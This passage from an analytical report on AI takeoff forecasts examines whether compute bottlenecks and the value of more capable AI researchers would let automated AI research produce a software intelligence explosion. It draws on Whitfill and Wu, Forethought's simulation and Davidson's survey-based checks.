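R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, R = L^0.5 × C^0.5, the constant-share form this report has used so far. At σ = 0 the inputs are strict complements, like taxis and drivers. One taxi and a hundred drivers can carry no more passengers at once than one taxi and one driver.

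The next table starts with one unit of each input and holds compute fixed.

| σ | Effort with 100 times more labour | Effort with 10,000 times more labour | Ceiling on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the feedback loop depends on σ. If σ is above 1, abundant labour eventually does nearly all the work that compute used to do, so the returns to research are λ/β, with no deduction for the fixed stock of chips. If σ is exactly 1, they are λα/β, as before. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off however much labour is added, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas eventually prevents an explosion, whatever the value of r. The only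 exception would be if better software made further improvements easier to find. But then a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Epoch AI used this argument against a lasting software explosion. It took an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and concluded that the loop would stop before software became ten times more efficient. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning. Economists' estimates of σ for other industries imply a maximum pace for AI research of between 2 and 100 times today's, and the manufacturing estimate implies a maximum of about 6 times.

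Forethought objects that these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. Applying them to a workforce thousands of times larger means guessing about a range nobody has observed. Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful.

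### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu set out to replace the borrowed figure with one from AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. Over that decade computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company trying to keep down the cost of its research should respond by using more compute per employee, so the strength of the response gives an estimate of σ:

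ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Each company has its own constant, which removes lasting differences in productivity between them.

This version gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. When compute became 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee. On this evidence, labour and compute are good substitutes, so a fixed stock of chips would do little to hold back a software explosion.

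Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the models, because researchers may learn little from a test on a GPT-2-sized model about what works in a model thousands of times larger. They replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for strict complements.

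An example with invented numbers shows how the same purchases can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose wages stay level, the price of computing falls tenfold and a company uses 100 times as much research compute per employee as before. Use has risen by the square of the change in price, so σ = 2. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 1,000-fold, so a full-size experiment needs 1,000 times the compute. At a tenth of the price, each experiment costs 100 times as much as before, and the company runs a tenth as many per employee. A hundredfold rise in price has reduced use only tenfold, which gives σ = 0.5. The company spent more per employee on large experiments as they became more expensive, as if it had no good alternative.

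The data are rough. Whitfill and Wu had total headcounts rather than numbers of researchers, and they filled many gaps in the wage data from job advertisements and salary websites. The research compute figures are the weakest. According to a news report, OpenAI spent one-third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. An error of the same size throughout would not affect the estimates, because the constant would absorb it. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

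The assumption weakens the second estimate the most, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is one of the two inputs whose effects the researchers wanted to compare. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Part of the gap may come from differences in what each source counts as training.

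Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, but it changed σ greatly. This test is weaker than it seems because they calculated research compute as a third of training compute, so the added variable is also part of the quantity being explained. Adding it would improve the fit even if experiments near the frontier had no special importance.

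The contrast between the two estimates held in every check Whitfill and Wu tried, including one that left out 2024, when AI may already have been helping with research. Both also helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive. The results do show that σ depends heavily on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

### Smaller and cheaper experiments

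Forethought doubts that they do. Researchers with plenty of time to think could design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and extrapolate from smaller models. They could also look for gains that need little testing, such as better scaffolding. Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, because a washing machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a model a thousand times smaller.

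Forethought also argues that if a shortage of near-frontier experiments could slow progress, it would already have done so. Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of full-size runs those chips could support has fallen over the past decade, yet software has kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4- to 5-fold a year for training runs and about 3.3-fold for chips, which implies that the number of possible runs fell by roughly a sixth to a third each year.

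This is good evidence against a strict need for full-size experiments. It is less informative about a takeoff on fixed hardware, because the compute available for smaller experiments grew rapidly throughout the decade. If smaller experiments can replace large ones only when they get more compute every year, they would not help once the stock of chips stopped growing.

More efficient software could relieve even that shortage. If a discovery halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Labour and experiments would then both grow in step with software. Because the ratio between them would not change, σ would no longer matter, and the returns to research would again be λ/β. But if developers use each gain to build a more capable model and need to run their next experiments at that larger scale, the advantage disappears.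 They could avoid this, at least for a while, by keeping capability fixed and working only on efficiency.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scales, but they already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might find better ways to do so.

Forethought's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. It bases this partly on how much it thinks an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress using today's chips. It considers a ceiling below 10 times the present pace implausible, and one below 30 times doubtful. These are judgements informed by conversations with AI researchers. Forethought gives labour and compute equal weight and regards this choice as less important than σ, but it changes the ceiling considerably.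 At σ = 0.83, the ceiling is 32 times the present pace with equal weights, about 8 times if compute has Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds, and about 98 times if it has Greenblatt's 0.4.

Even a hard ceiling might have little effect at first. With equal weights, 100 times more labour raises effort 6-fold at σ = 0.83, compared with 10-fold under Cobb-Douglas. With 100,000 times more labour, effort rises 20-fold at σ = 0.83 and 316-fold under Cobb-Douglas. Forethought therefore expects compute to slow the later stages of an explosion more than its beginning. It gives a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

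### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of existing data would add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. The most direct experiment would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves its software. Random budgets would avoid a problem with company records, in which the most promising teams may get the most chips, so a correlation between compute and success can't establish which caused which.

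Ho and Whitfill also propose testing algorithms that work in small training runs in large ones. If most of the gains carry over, researchers can do much of their work with little compute, and the first of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates becomes more believable. Other experiments would vary algorithms and training data separately to show how much of the measured progress comes from better data. If most of it does, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely, though AI systems might also learn to produce and filter data. They concede that a proper test at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

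Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, examined which individual innovations depend on large amounts of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, later studied how much compute developers needed to create them. Neither study randomly assigned labour and compute to research teams.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of that kind. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed one as evidence that AI companies could provide, and acknowledged that it would be expensive. A month later, Tadepalli left the role of experiment compute to future research.

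Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options. Companies could vary AI labour instead of human labour in the trial, or ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Under Cobb-Douglas, the speed-up from doubling both should equal the product of the two separate speed-ups. If managers expect 1.2 times the progress from more researchers, 1.3 times from more compute and 1.8 times from both, the combined speed-up exceeds the product of the separate ones (1.56), which implies that σ is below 1.

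## How do modellers turn capability gains into extra researchers?

Most historical estimates of r measure how much less compute it takes to train a model to the same capability, but developers can also use the saved compute to train more capable models. A takeoff model that combines both effects in a single r has to assume how many extra AI researchers a given improvement in their capability is equivalent to. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden chose a value for Forethought's 2025 simulation of a software intelligence explosion, and their forecast that progress would probably accelerate depends on it.

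### Counting a better researcher as extra copies

The simulation's unit for software is parallel copies of an AI researcher, so modellers have to convert any gain in capability into copies. Forethought converts a gain into its copy-equivalent, which is the number of extra copies that would have sped up research by the same amount.

The conversion depends on how much extra copies speed up progress. At the central value of λα = 0.3, doubling the number of copies multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. A capability gain that doubles the pace is therefore equivalent to having about ten times as many copies (1/0.3 = 3.3 doublings). The same gain is equivalent to about 100 times as many at λα = 0.15, the bottom of Forethought's range, and only about three times as many at 0.6, the top. A capability gain is thus worth more copies when parallel workers get in each other's way more.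 Forethought knows of no good evidence on the value of λ.

In the online discussion of Forethought's paper, a reader objected that a superhuman researcher might make advances that no number of ordinary people could make in the same time. Davidson replied that the model converts a small gain in ability into extra copies and then chains many such steps together, so it never directly compares a superhuman researcher with a large number of ordinary ones. Suppose that raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and that tripling their number does the same. If every further standard deviation multiplies the pace by another 1.5, researchers who make progress ten times as fast are nearly six standard deviations above average. The model would treat them as equivalent to about 500 times as many average researchers, even if a workforce of that size could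 never do the same work.

Davidson conceded that this method unrealistically assumes both that capability converts into copies and that additional copies keep helping without limit. He hopes the two errors roughly cancel, because most of the "copies" late in the simulation are really capability gains. The method requires each step up in capability to speed up research by about as much as the previous step.

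### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought starts with the estimate of r = 1.4 for computer vision, which it considers the best data available, and makes five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also gives more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Less growth in experiment compute | × 0.75 | 3 |
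| No growth in the scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The adjustment for capability starts from a doubling of training efficiency, which lets the developer train a model with twice as much effective compute. Forethought counts two benefits. One is that the new model takes less compute to run than an equally good model built with the old methods. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper found that developers get the most from a training budget by increasing model size and data in equal proportion. If a better algorithm makes a model half as large with no loss of quality, running it takes half as much compute, but training it takes only a quarter as much, because the model needs half as many examples and each takes half the compute. By this logic, doubling training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run the model by a factor of √2, which is worth half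 a doubling of the copies the developer can run.

The other benefit is that the new model is more capable. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the two benefits together are worth about 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and settles on 2.

This multiplier assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in the past. Forethought calls this assumption arguably aggressive, since developers may have to use a lot of compute to generate good data. Past models could learn from text already on the internet, and more AI researchers can't find another source like it. Davidson agreed with a reader that the treatment of data is one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He added that internet text is poorly suited to teaching many real-world skills, so AI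 researchers might be able to write better training material.

The increase from 2.8 to 4 allows for fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, which the vision data leave out. These methods helped produce OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and can make AI systems think faster. But Forethought suspects they may soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stays the same. The factor of 1.45 is an uncalculated judgement that weighs these considerations.

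The next adjustment cuts r by a quarter because developers would no longer get more compute for experiments each year. In the past, compute growth let them run more and more experiments the size of GPT-3. Forethought keeps the deduction small because growing compute never increased the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and because improvements after training depend less on experiments. Forethought's earlier report halved its range for r to account for the same lack of compute growth. Halving r at this step would give a final r of about 0.8 instead of 1.2.

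Growing hardware may also have helped by letting researchers look for algorithms that work only at each new scale, where nobody had yet taken the easy gains. A fixed stock of chips would offer no new scales to explore. To estimate the effect, Forethought compares the 9-month doubling time behind the vision estimate with OpenAI's 16-month figure, which is based on the compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. The resulting adjustment is the largest downward one, and the evidence for its size is indirect. The two figures come from different methods and periods, so scale alone may not explain the gap. Forethought also notes that OpenAI's method doesn't hold hardware fixed, because the hardware needed for a given accuracy shrinks over time. Progress at a fixed scale might be slightly faster.

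There is some support for making this kind of deduction for language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of innovations that help more as training compute grows. If so, part of past progress came from using old ideas on more hardware, and a software-only takeoff could not repeat that part.

The last adjustment converts today's estimate of r into one for 2030. Forethought assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its effective limit, and that r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.7, it falls by 0.17 each time. Training algorithms improve by an order of magnitude roughly every two years, and Forethought allows for three by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5. Whatever the starting value, this adjustment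 multiplies r by 0.7.

Forethought then gives r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of its estimate of 1.2. Within that range, it assigns equal probability to equal ratios, so r is as likely to be between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. The chance that r starts above 1 is therefore about 58%.

### How much depends on the capability multiplier

Every adjustment is in effect a multiplication, so the final r is about 0.6 times whatever capability multiplier the modeller chooses. The next table shows r for different multipliers. Only the row for a multiplier of 2 comes from Forethought. The other rows change the multiplier but keep Forethought's remaining adjustments and threefold range.

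| Capability multiplier | Central r | Range | Chance that r starts above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 27% |
| 1.7 (small machine-learning experiments) | 1.0 | 0.3 to 3.1 | 51% |
| 2 (Forethought's choice) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 58% |
| 2.5 (studies of human productivity) | 1.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | 68% |

The central estimate passes 1 at a multiplier of about 1.7, the value suggested by the machine-learning experiments, which Forethought trusts more than the productivity studies. On the experiments alone, acceleration would be about as likely as not. Adding the productivity studies makes it more likely than not.

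A multiplier of 1 consists of 0.5 from the lower cost of running the model and 0.5 from the model's greater ability. If greater ability were worth nothing, the multiplier would be 0.5 and r would be 0.3.

The multiplier needed to bring r to 1 also depends on the starting estimate. If the chain began with Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models instead of 1.4 for vision, the multiplier would need to be about 1.2. With their own vision estimate of 1.26, it would need to be about 1.9. A high estimate for language models would therefore make the forecast depend much less on the value of capability, but only if that estimate holds up despite doubts about how to measure research effort.

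### What happens without capability gains

Forethought checked its estimate by leaving out capability gains and counting only gains in the efficiency of running models. It again started from an r of 1.4 for vision. By the Chinchilla reasoning, a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. The r for running efficiency would therefore be between 0.7 and 1.4, and Forethought used a value of about 1.

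Forethought then raised the estimate to between 1 and 2, because developers have other ways to make models cheaper to run. They can train a small model to imitate a large one, send easy tasks to smaller models, remove parts of a network that do little, store its numbers less precisely, or reuse saved results. It concluded that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without capability gains.

This range isn't comparable with the main estimate of 1.2, because the check leaves out the three adjustments that lower the main estimate from 4. Multiplying the check's range of 1 to 2 by the same three factors (0.75, 9/16 and 0.7) gives a range of 0.3 to 0.6.

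Two of those adjustments clearly belong in the check. A fixed stock of chips limits experiments whether researchers are trying to make models more capable or more efficient. Returns should also get worse over time in both cases, perhaps faster for efficiency alone. Forethought thinks there may be much less room to reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability than to raise ability with a given amount of compute. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single word.

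The adjustment for hardware scale is more debatable, because it may overlap with the earlier reduction for runtime efficiency. OpenAI's vision data require neither a correction for scale nor a conversion from training efficiency, because they cover runtime efficiency directly. The efficiency of running image-recognition systems doubled every 15 months, while the number of vision authors doubled about every 13. Dividing 13 by 15 gives r = 0.87 for runtime efficiency. Raising this by up to a factor of two for other ways to save compute, and then applying the remaining two adjustments, gives a range of about 0.5 to 0.9 for r.

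Either way, the central estimate for efficiency alone is below 1. More efficient AI researchers would still speed up research when they first took it over, but their progress would then probably slow down. In this model, the case for acceleration depends on AI researchers becoming more capable.

### How far software is from its limit

The simulation lowers r steadily to zero at the effective limit, so r eventually falls below 1 even if it starts above it. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in doublings, and progress begins to slow. If it starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for almost three-quarters of the way. Forethought warns that this steady decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit if further gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within an order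 of magnitude of it.

Forethought puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the software that first automates AI research. It derives this figure from a comparison with the human brain. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of learning take about 10^24 operations. The first AI to automate research might need 10^28 operations to train, which would make human learning about four orders of magnitude more efficient. Both numbers are uncertain, so the gap could be two to six orders of magnitude.

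Human learning isn't the best possible either. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in thirty years, far too few for a network of its size under the Chinchilla scaling law. Forethought also guesses that learning could become 3 to 300 times as efficient with better data, 3 to 100 times with freedom from the brain's physical constraints, 3 to 30 times with better learning algorithms, and 3 to 10 times with closer coordination between minds. With a few other items, these gains total 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top of this range to 10, because 14 seems extreme and some gains may overlap.

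One reader of Forethought's paper asked why better learning algorithms should be worth at most a factor of 30, rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson agreed that this estimate is especially poorly grounded. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess how large such gains could be, then had others review the answers. Another reader doubted that the high end was so extreme, since transistor costs fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

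Forethought is cautious mainly because no recorded gain in AI training efficiency comes close to these numbers. The best-documented case it cites is a hundredfold gain over three years at the level of GPT-2. Davidson accepted a reader's point that this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the historical figures measure how much less compute it took to reach a fixed level of ability, while the limit concerns how much ability a fixed amount of compute can produce.

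### Three years of progress in one

The simulation repeatedly picks random values, within their ranges, for r, the distance to the limit, the penalty for parallel work and the initial speed-up. It then counts how often AI makes a given amount of progress within a given time.

| Progress, in years at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
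| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought says to take at most one digit of these figures seriously, so its headline forecasts are about 60% and 20%. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, or between GPT-3.5 and o3, and corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

These are years of overall AI progress, and Forethought assumes that software supplied only half of that progress in the past. Getting three years of overall progress from software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software progress. To fit that into one year, software has to improve six times as fast as it does now.

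Five AI researchers were surveyed about how much full automation would initially speed up software progress. Their answers imply a factor of 10 when they estimated the total directly, and 28 when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately. Interviews about working with less compute led to an estimate of 21. Forethought's central value is lower, at 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

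To see how much this range contributes, suppose that progress jumps to its new speed and stays there, with no feedback to accelerate or slow it. The initial speed-up has a 60% chance of being at least sixfold and a 17% chance of being at least twentyfold, which is enough for ten years of progress in one. These figures are almost the same as the simulation's 57% and 18%. Over a full year, the simulated runs that accelerate and those that slow down roughly balance out.

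Feedback has a clearer effect on the four-month figures. At a steady pace, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be about 21%, and ten years' progress would be impossible within Forethought's range. The simulation gives chances of 41% and 12%, respectively. So r has the most effect on how much progress happens in the fastest few months.

The distance to the limit also matters mainly for extreme outcomes. After the readers' criticisms, Davidson reran the simulation with the limit up to 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points.

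Forethought also modelled AI taking over research gradually, over five years. It removed the last downward adjustment, which gave r a central value of 1.7, and placed the limit three orders of magnitude further away, because the simulation now began with less advanced software. The chance of making three years' progress in one year rose only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of making ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. Davidson attributed this increase to the higher parameters. If they had been left unchanged, modelling a gradual transition would have made takeoff slower.

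A low capability multiplier would make even the more modest forecast less likely. With a multiplier of 1, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. If r then stayed at 0.6, making three years of progress in one would require an initial speed-up of about 14 instead of 6. Under Forethought's range for the speed-up, the chance of one that large is about 29%, half the probability in its forecast.

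## How much faster does research go with more capable researchers?

Forethought's capability multiplier of 2 is a compromise between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Neither estimate comes from AI systems doing AI research, so Davidson and Houlden had to convert both into equivalent numbers of AI copies.

### From a better model to a number of copies

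Both figures count doublings in the useful output a model produces per unit of compute used to run it. Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice the effective compute of the old one, and it does 2.3 times as much useful work on the same chips. The new model is then worth 2.3 times as many copies of the old one, or about 1.2 doublings (2^1.2 ≈ 2.3). Forethought adds half a doubling because better training methods also reduce the compute needed to run the model, which gives 1.7. In the productivity studies, greater ability is worth 2 doublings, or four times as many copies, and adding the same half doubling gives 2.5.

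Davidson had used the range of one to two doublings in an earlier online exchange. It was his main reason for thinking a software explosion was more likely than another forecaster did.

Forethought's paper reports the two results in a single sentence and links to an online document for the underlying estimates. Both are indirect evidence of how much more capable researchers speed up research. In a small experiment, researchers can vary the training compute and measure the effect exactly, but the tasks are much simpler than research and easier to score. Studies of people cover real work but can't vary training compute, so a modeller has to assume how much extra compute would produce the advantage one worker has over another.

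The figures are easier to judge as changes in research speed. A tenfold increase in effective compute is 3.3 doublings. At Forethought's central value of λα = 0.3, the multipliers imply these speed-ups.

| Evidence | Doublings of copies from greater ability | With cheaper running added | Research speed-up per tenfold increase, from ability alone | With cheaper running added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
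| Small machine-learning experiments | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Forethought's choice | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Human productivity studies | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

### Davidson's check against a survey

After a reader questioned whether capability can be converted into copies at all, Davidson calculated that, under his central parameters, a tenfold increase in effective training compute would make research 4 times as fast. His estimate from other evidence was only 2.2 times as fast. He called this a fairly big discrepancy and said he might have given too much weight to capability.

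The lower figure combines a survey with a conversion from compute to ability. The survey comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to imagine two versions of their company, one where everybody was as good as the company's best person and one where everybody was as good as its median person. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version. Choosing better experiments would alone make research 3.25 times as fast, which is nearly two-thirds of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale.

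Only eight people answered, none had seen either company, and the people asking were their friends. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of 4 before they saw the answers. Even in a larger sample, colleagues may credit a company's best researchers with some results that came from the extra computing power and more promising projects those researchers often get.

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute could allow three times as many AI copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better at its profession. He also puts the gap between the median employee of an AI company and its best few researchers at about 3 standard deviations. On these numbers, crossing the gap takes 2.5 tenfold increases. If crossing it makes research 6.25 times as fast, each tenfold increase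 multiplies research speed by about 2.1, close to Davidson's 2.2.

Davidson's first answer was lower still, at 1.5, because he had started from 2.5 instead of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland use 2.5 for a different comparison, in which a company replaces its actual mix of staff with people as good as its best. They assume a real company is already halfway between all-median and all-best, so they take the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5. A commenter pointed out that this was the wrong comparison for AI researchers. When a developer improves the model, every copy gets better at once, so the whole workforce moves from the median to the top. Davidson corrected his spreadsheet, and the result rose to 2.2.

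### How large is the remaining gap?

The commenter thought 4 would still fall within a 90% range around the corrected estimate, given reasonable uncertainty about the inputs. Davidson also noted that Greenblatt spends only part of each compute gain on ability. The rest goes to extra copies and faster thinking, which the 2.2 figure doesn't include.

That omission may explain much of the gap. The 4 matches the last column of the table, so it probably includes the benefit of lower running costs. At Forethought's central parameters, tripling the number of copies makes research 1.4 times as fast, and thinking 1.25 times as fast multiplies that by another 1.1. Multiplying these by 2.2 gives about 3.4, compared with 4.

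This lowers the forecast's multiplier from 2 to about 1.8, and r from 1.2 to about 1.1. If the 2.2 instead covered every benefit of better training, the multiplier would be about 1.1 and r would be 0.7. So the check is compatible with slow acceleration or with none, depending on what Davidson's two numbers include.

Davidson had another reason to think the survey-based estimate was too low. He calculated that doubling effective training compute, with the number of copies unchanged, would help less than running twice as many copies, which seemed wrong to him. At the uncorrected figure of 1.5 per tenfold increase, doubling effective compute makes research 13% faster, while doubling the copies makes it 23% faster at λα = 0.3. At 2.2, doubling effective compute makes it 27% faster, slightly more than doubling the copies does.

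### How much ability does compute buy?

The weakest part of the check is probably the figure of 1.2 standard deviations, which Redwood Research supports mainly with exam results. GPT-4 used the equivalent of roughly 10 to 30 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. Its scores were higher by 0.5 standard deviations of human test-takers' scores on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on advanced placement calculus. OpenAI's reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and in a mathematics competition, both from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3. Greenblatt thinks each step took about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

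Other comparisons give larger numbers. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly better than the best. It improved by nearly two standard deviations with less than three times the compute, or about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. Greenblatt trusts this estimate less than the exams because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and because the stronger final version took more compute to pass through the same levels.

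The result depends heavily on how many standard deviations of capability a tenfold increase in compute is assumed to add. The survey's factor of 6.25 over 3 standard deviations implies that each standard deviation makes research about 1.8 times as fast. If a tenfold increase in compute added 2.3 standard deviations instead of 1.2, the check would give a factor of 4. If it added 4 standard deviations, as in Go, the check would give a factor of more than 11. Greenblatt describes his estimate as a bit above one standard deviation, "with huge error bars".

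Exams are also a questionable measure of research ability. Test questions have known answers and take minutes, whereas a researcher may wait weeks to learn whether an idea was good. An AI system could gain a standard deviation on the law school test without getting much better at choosing experiments, a skill that accounts for nearly two-thirds of the advantage in the survey. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes standard deviations from the general population with those from particular professions.

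### The same factor at every step

The survey and the exams cover the human range of ability, but the forecast concerns AI researchers who are better than anyone alive. Davidson extrapolates to that range by assuming that each further step in ability multiplies the pace of research by the same factor as the step before.

An invented example shows the effect of this assumption. An AI researcher improves in three equal steps, and the first step doubles the pace of research. Each step also uses up some easy ideas, which divides the rate of progress from a given research effort by 1.8. For simplicity, the AI never gets cheaper to run.

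| Value of further ability | Speed-up from each step | All three steps combined | Pace after three steps, compared with the start | Equivalent number of copies (λα = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 1.4 | about 1,000 |
| Falling | 2, 1.5, 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 | about 70 |
| Rising | 2, 2.5, 3 | 15 | 2.6 | about 8,300 |

After the first step, all three researchers work 11% faster than at the start. If value falls, progress drops below its original pace at the second step and keeps slowing. If value rises, progress accelerates at an increasing rate. Someone who measured only the first step could not tell which of the three outcomes would follow.

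The forecasts go well beyond the available measurements. In the conversion Davidson used, the gap between the median employee and the best equals 2.5 tenfold increases in effective compute. Redwood Research's median expectation is about six tenfold increases in the first year after full automation, which would take AI researchers from slightly below the best humans to about 6 standard deviations above them. Greenblatt compares this to starting at the level of the best person in a profession and improving by slightly more than the gap between the median member and the best.

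Small differences in the factor also compound over six steps. Before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, a factor of 2.2 per step multiplies the pace of research by about 110, and a factor of 4 multiplies it by about 4,100.

### What the spread among scientists suggests

The distribution of productivity among people can partly test how research speed depends on researchers' capability. If ability follows a bell curve and each additional standard deviation of ability multiplies productivity by the same factor, then productivity is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume this distribution for the researchers at their fictional AI company.

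A power law has a heavier top end than a lognormal distribution. In one simple version, productivity doubles whenever a person's rank improves tenfold, for example from 1,000th to 100th. Redwood Research gives approximate ranks for a profession of 2 million people. The median person is 1,000,000th, and people one, two, three and four standard deviations above the median are about 300,000th, 50,000th, 2,700th and 63rd. Under this power law, the four steps multiply productivity by about 1.4, 1.7, 2.4 and 3.1, whereas a lognormal distribution would give the same factor at each step.

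Recent studies give some support to both power-law and lognormal distributions. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimated how much researchers in many fields produce from given resources. Their productivity varied by roughly a factor of ten, about as much as programmers' coding speed varied in a 1968 study. Productivity followed a power law among the top 20% of researchers, and also among the top 1%. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) compared several distributions for the number of articles that researchers publish and found that a lognormal fitted best.

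Both results can be true, since a lognormal may fit researchers as a whole but not those at the very top. The top matters more for takeoff, so the power law is mild evidence that the factor rises. But the most productive scientists may also attract the best students and collaborators, and a modeller who attributes those people's contributions to the scientists' own ability will overstate the value of ability.

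The evidence on AI researchers is even less direct. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found a median h-index of around 10 in all five subfields, and few researchers reached 50. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. It rises with the length of a career and the popularity of a topic, so a fivefold gap between two researchers doesn't mean that one would improve a company's models five times as fast. None of these studies measured how much a better AI researcher speeds up a whole company's work, which is the quantity needed for the takeoff models.

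### Could the next step be worth more?

The reader who questioned Davidson's conversion gave a reason to expect the factor to rise. Human researchers compete with others of similar ability, so someone else has usually already found the ideas within their reach. An AI smarter than everyone before it faces no such competition, so it may find many ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for anyone else. The next, smarter AI may do the same.

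The reader compared this to a person who could memorise and understand the entire internet. That person would see connections that no group of specialists could, and past rates of diminishing returns would be a poor guide to their first year of work. The effect would be strongest if progress depended on understanding complicated things deeply. The reader thought machine learning currently depends less on such understanding than other hard sciences do, but that this could change once the researchers were superhuman.

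Davidson found the argument interesting and proposed testing it on people. If being first matters, the value of extra ability should rise towards the top of a field. The survey compared the median employee with the best, but he suspected that comparing the tenth-best with the best might have produced a similar speed-up. Since the tenth-best is much closer to the best than the median is, that would mean a higher factor per step. Nobody has reported such a survey, so this remains a guess.

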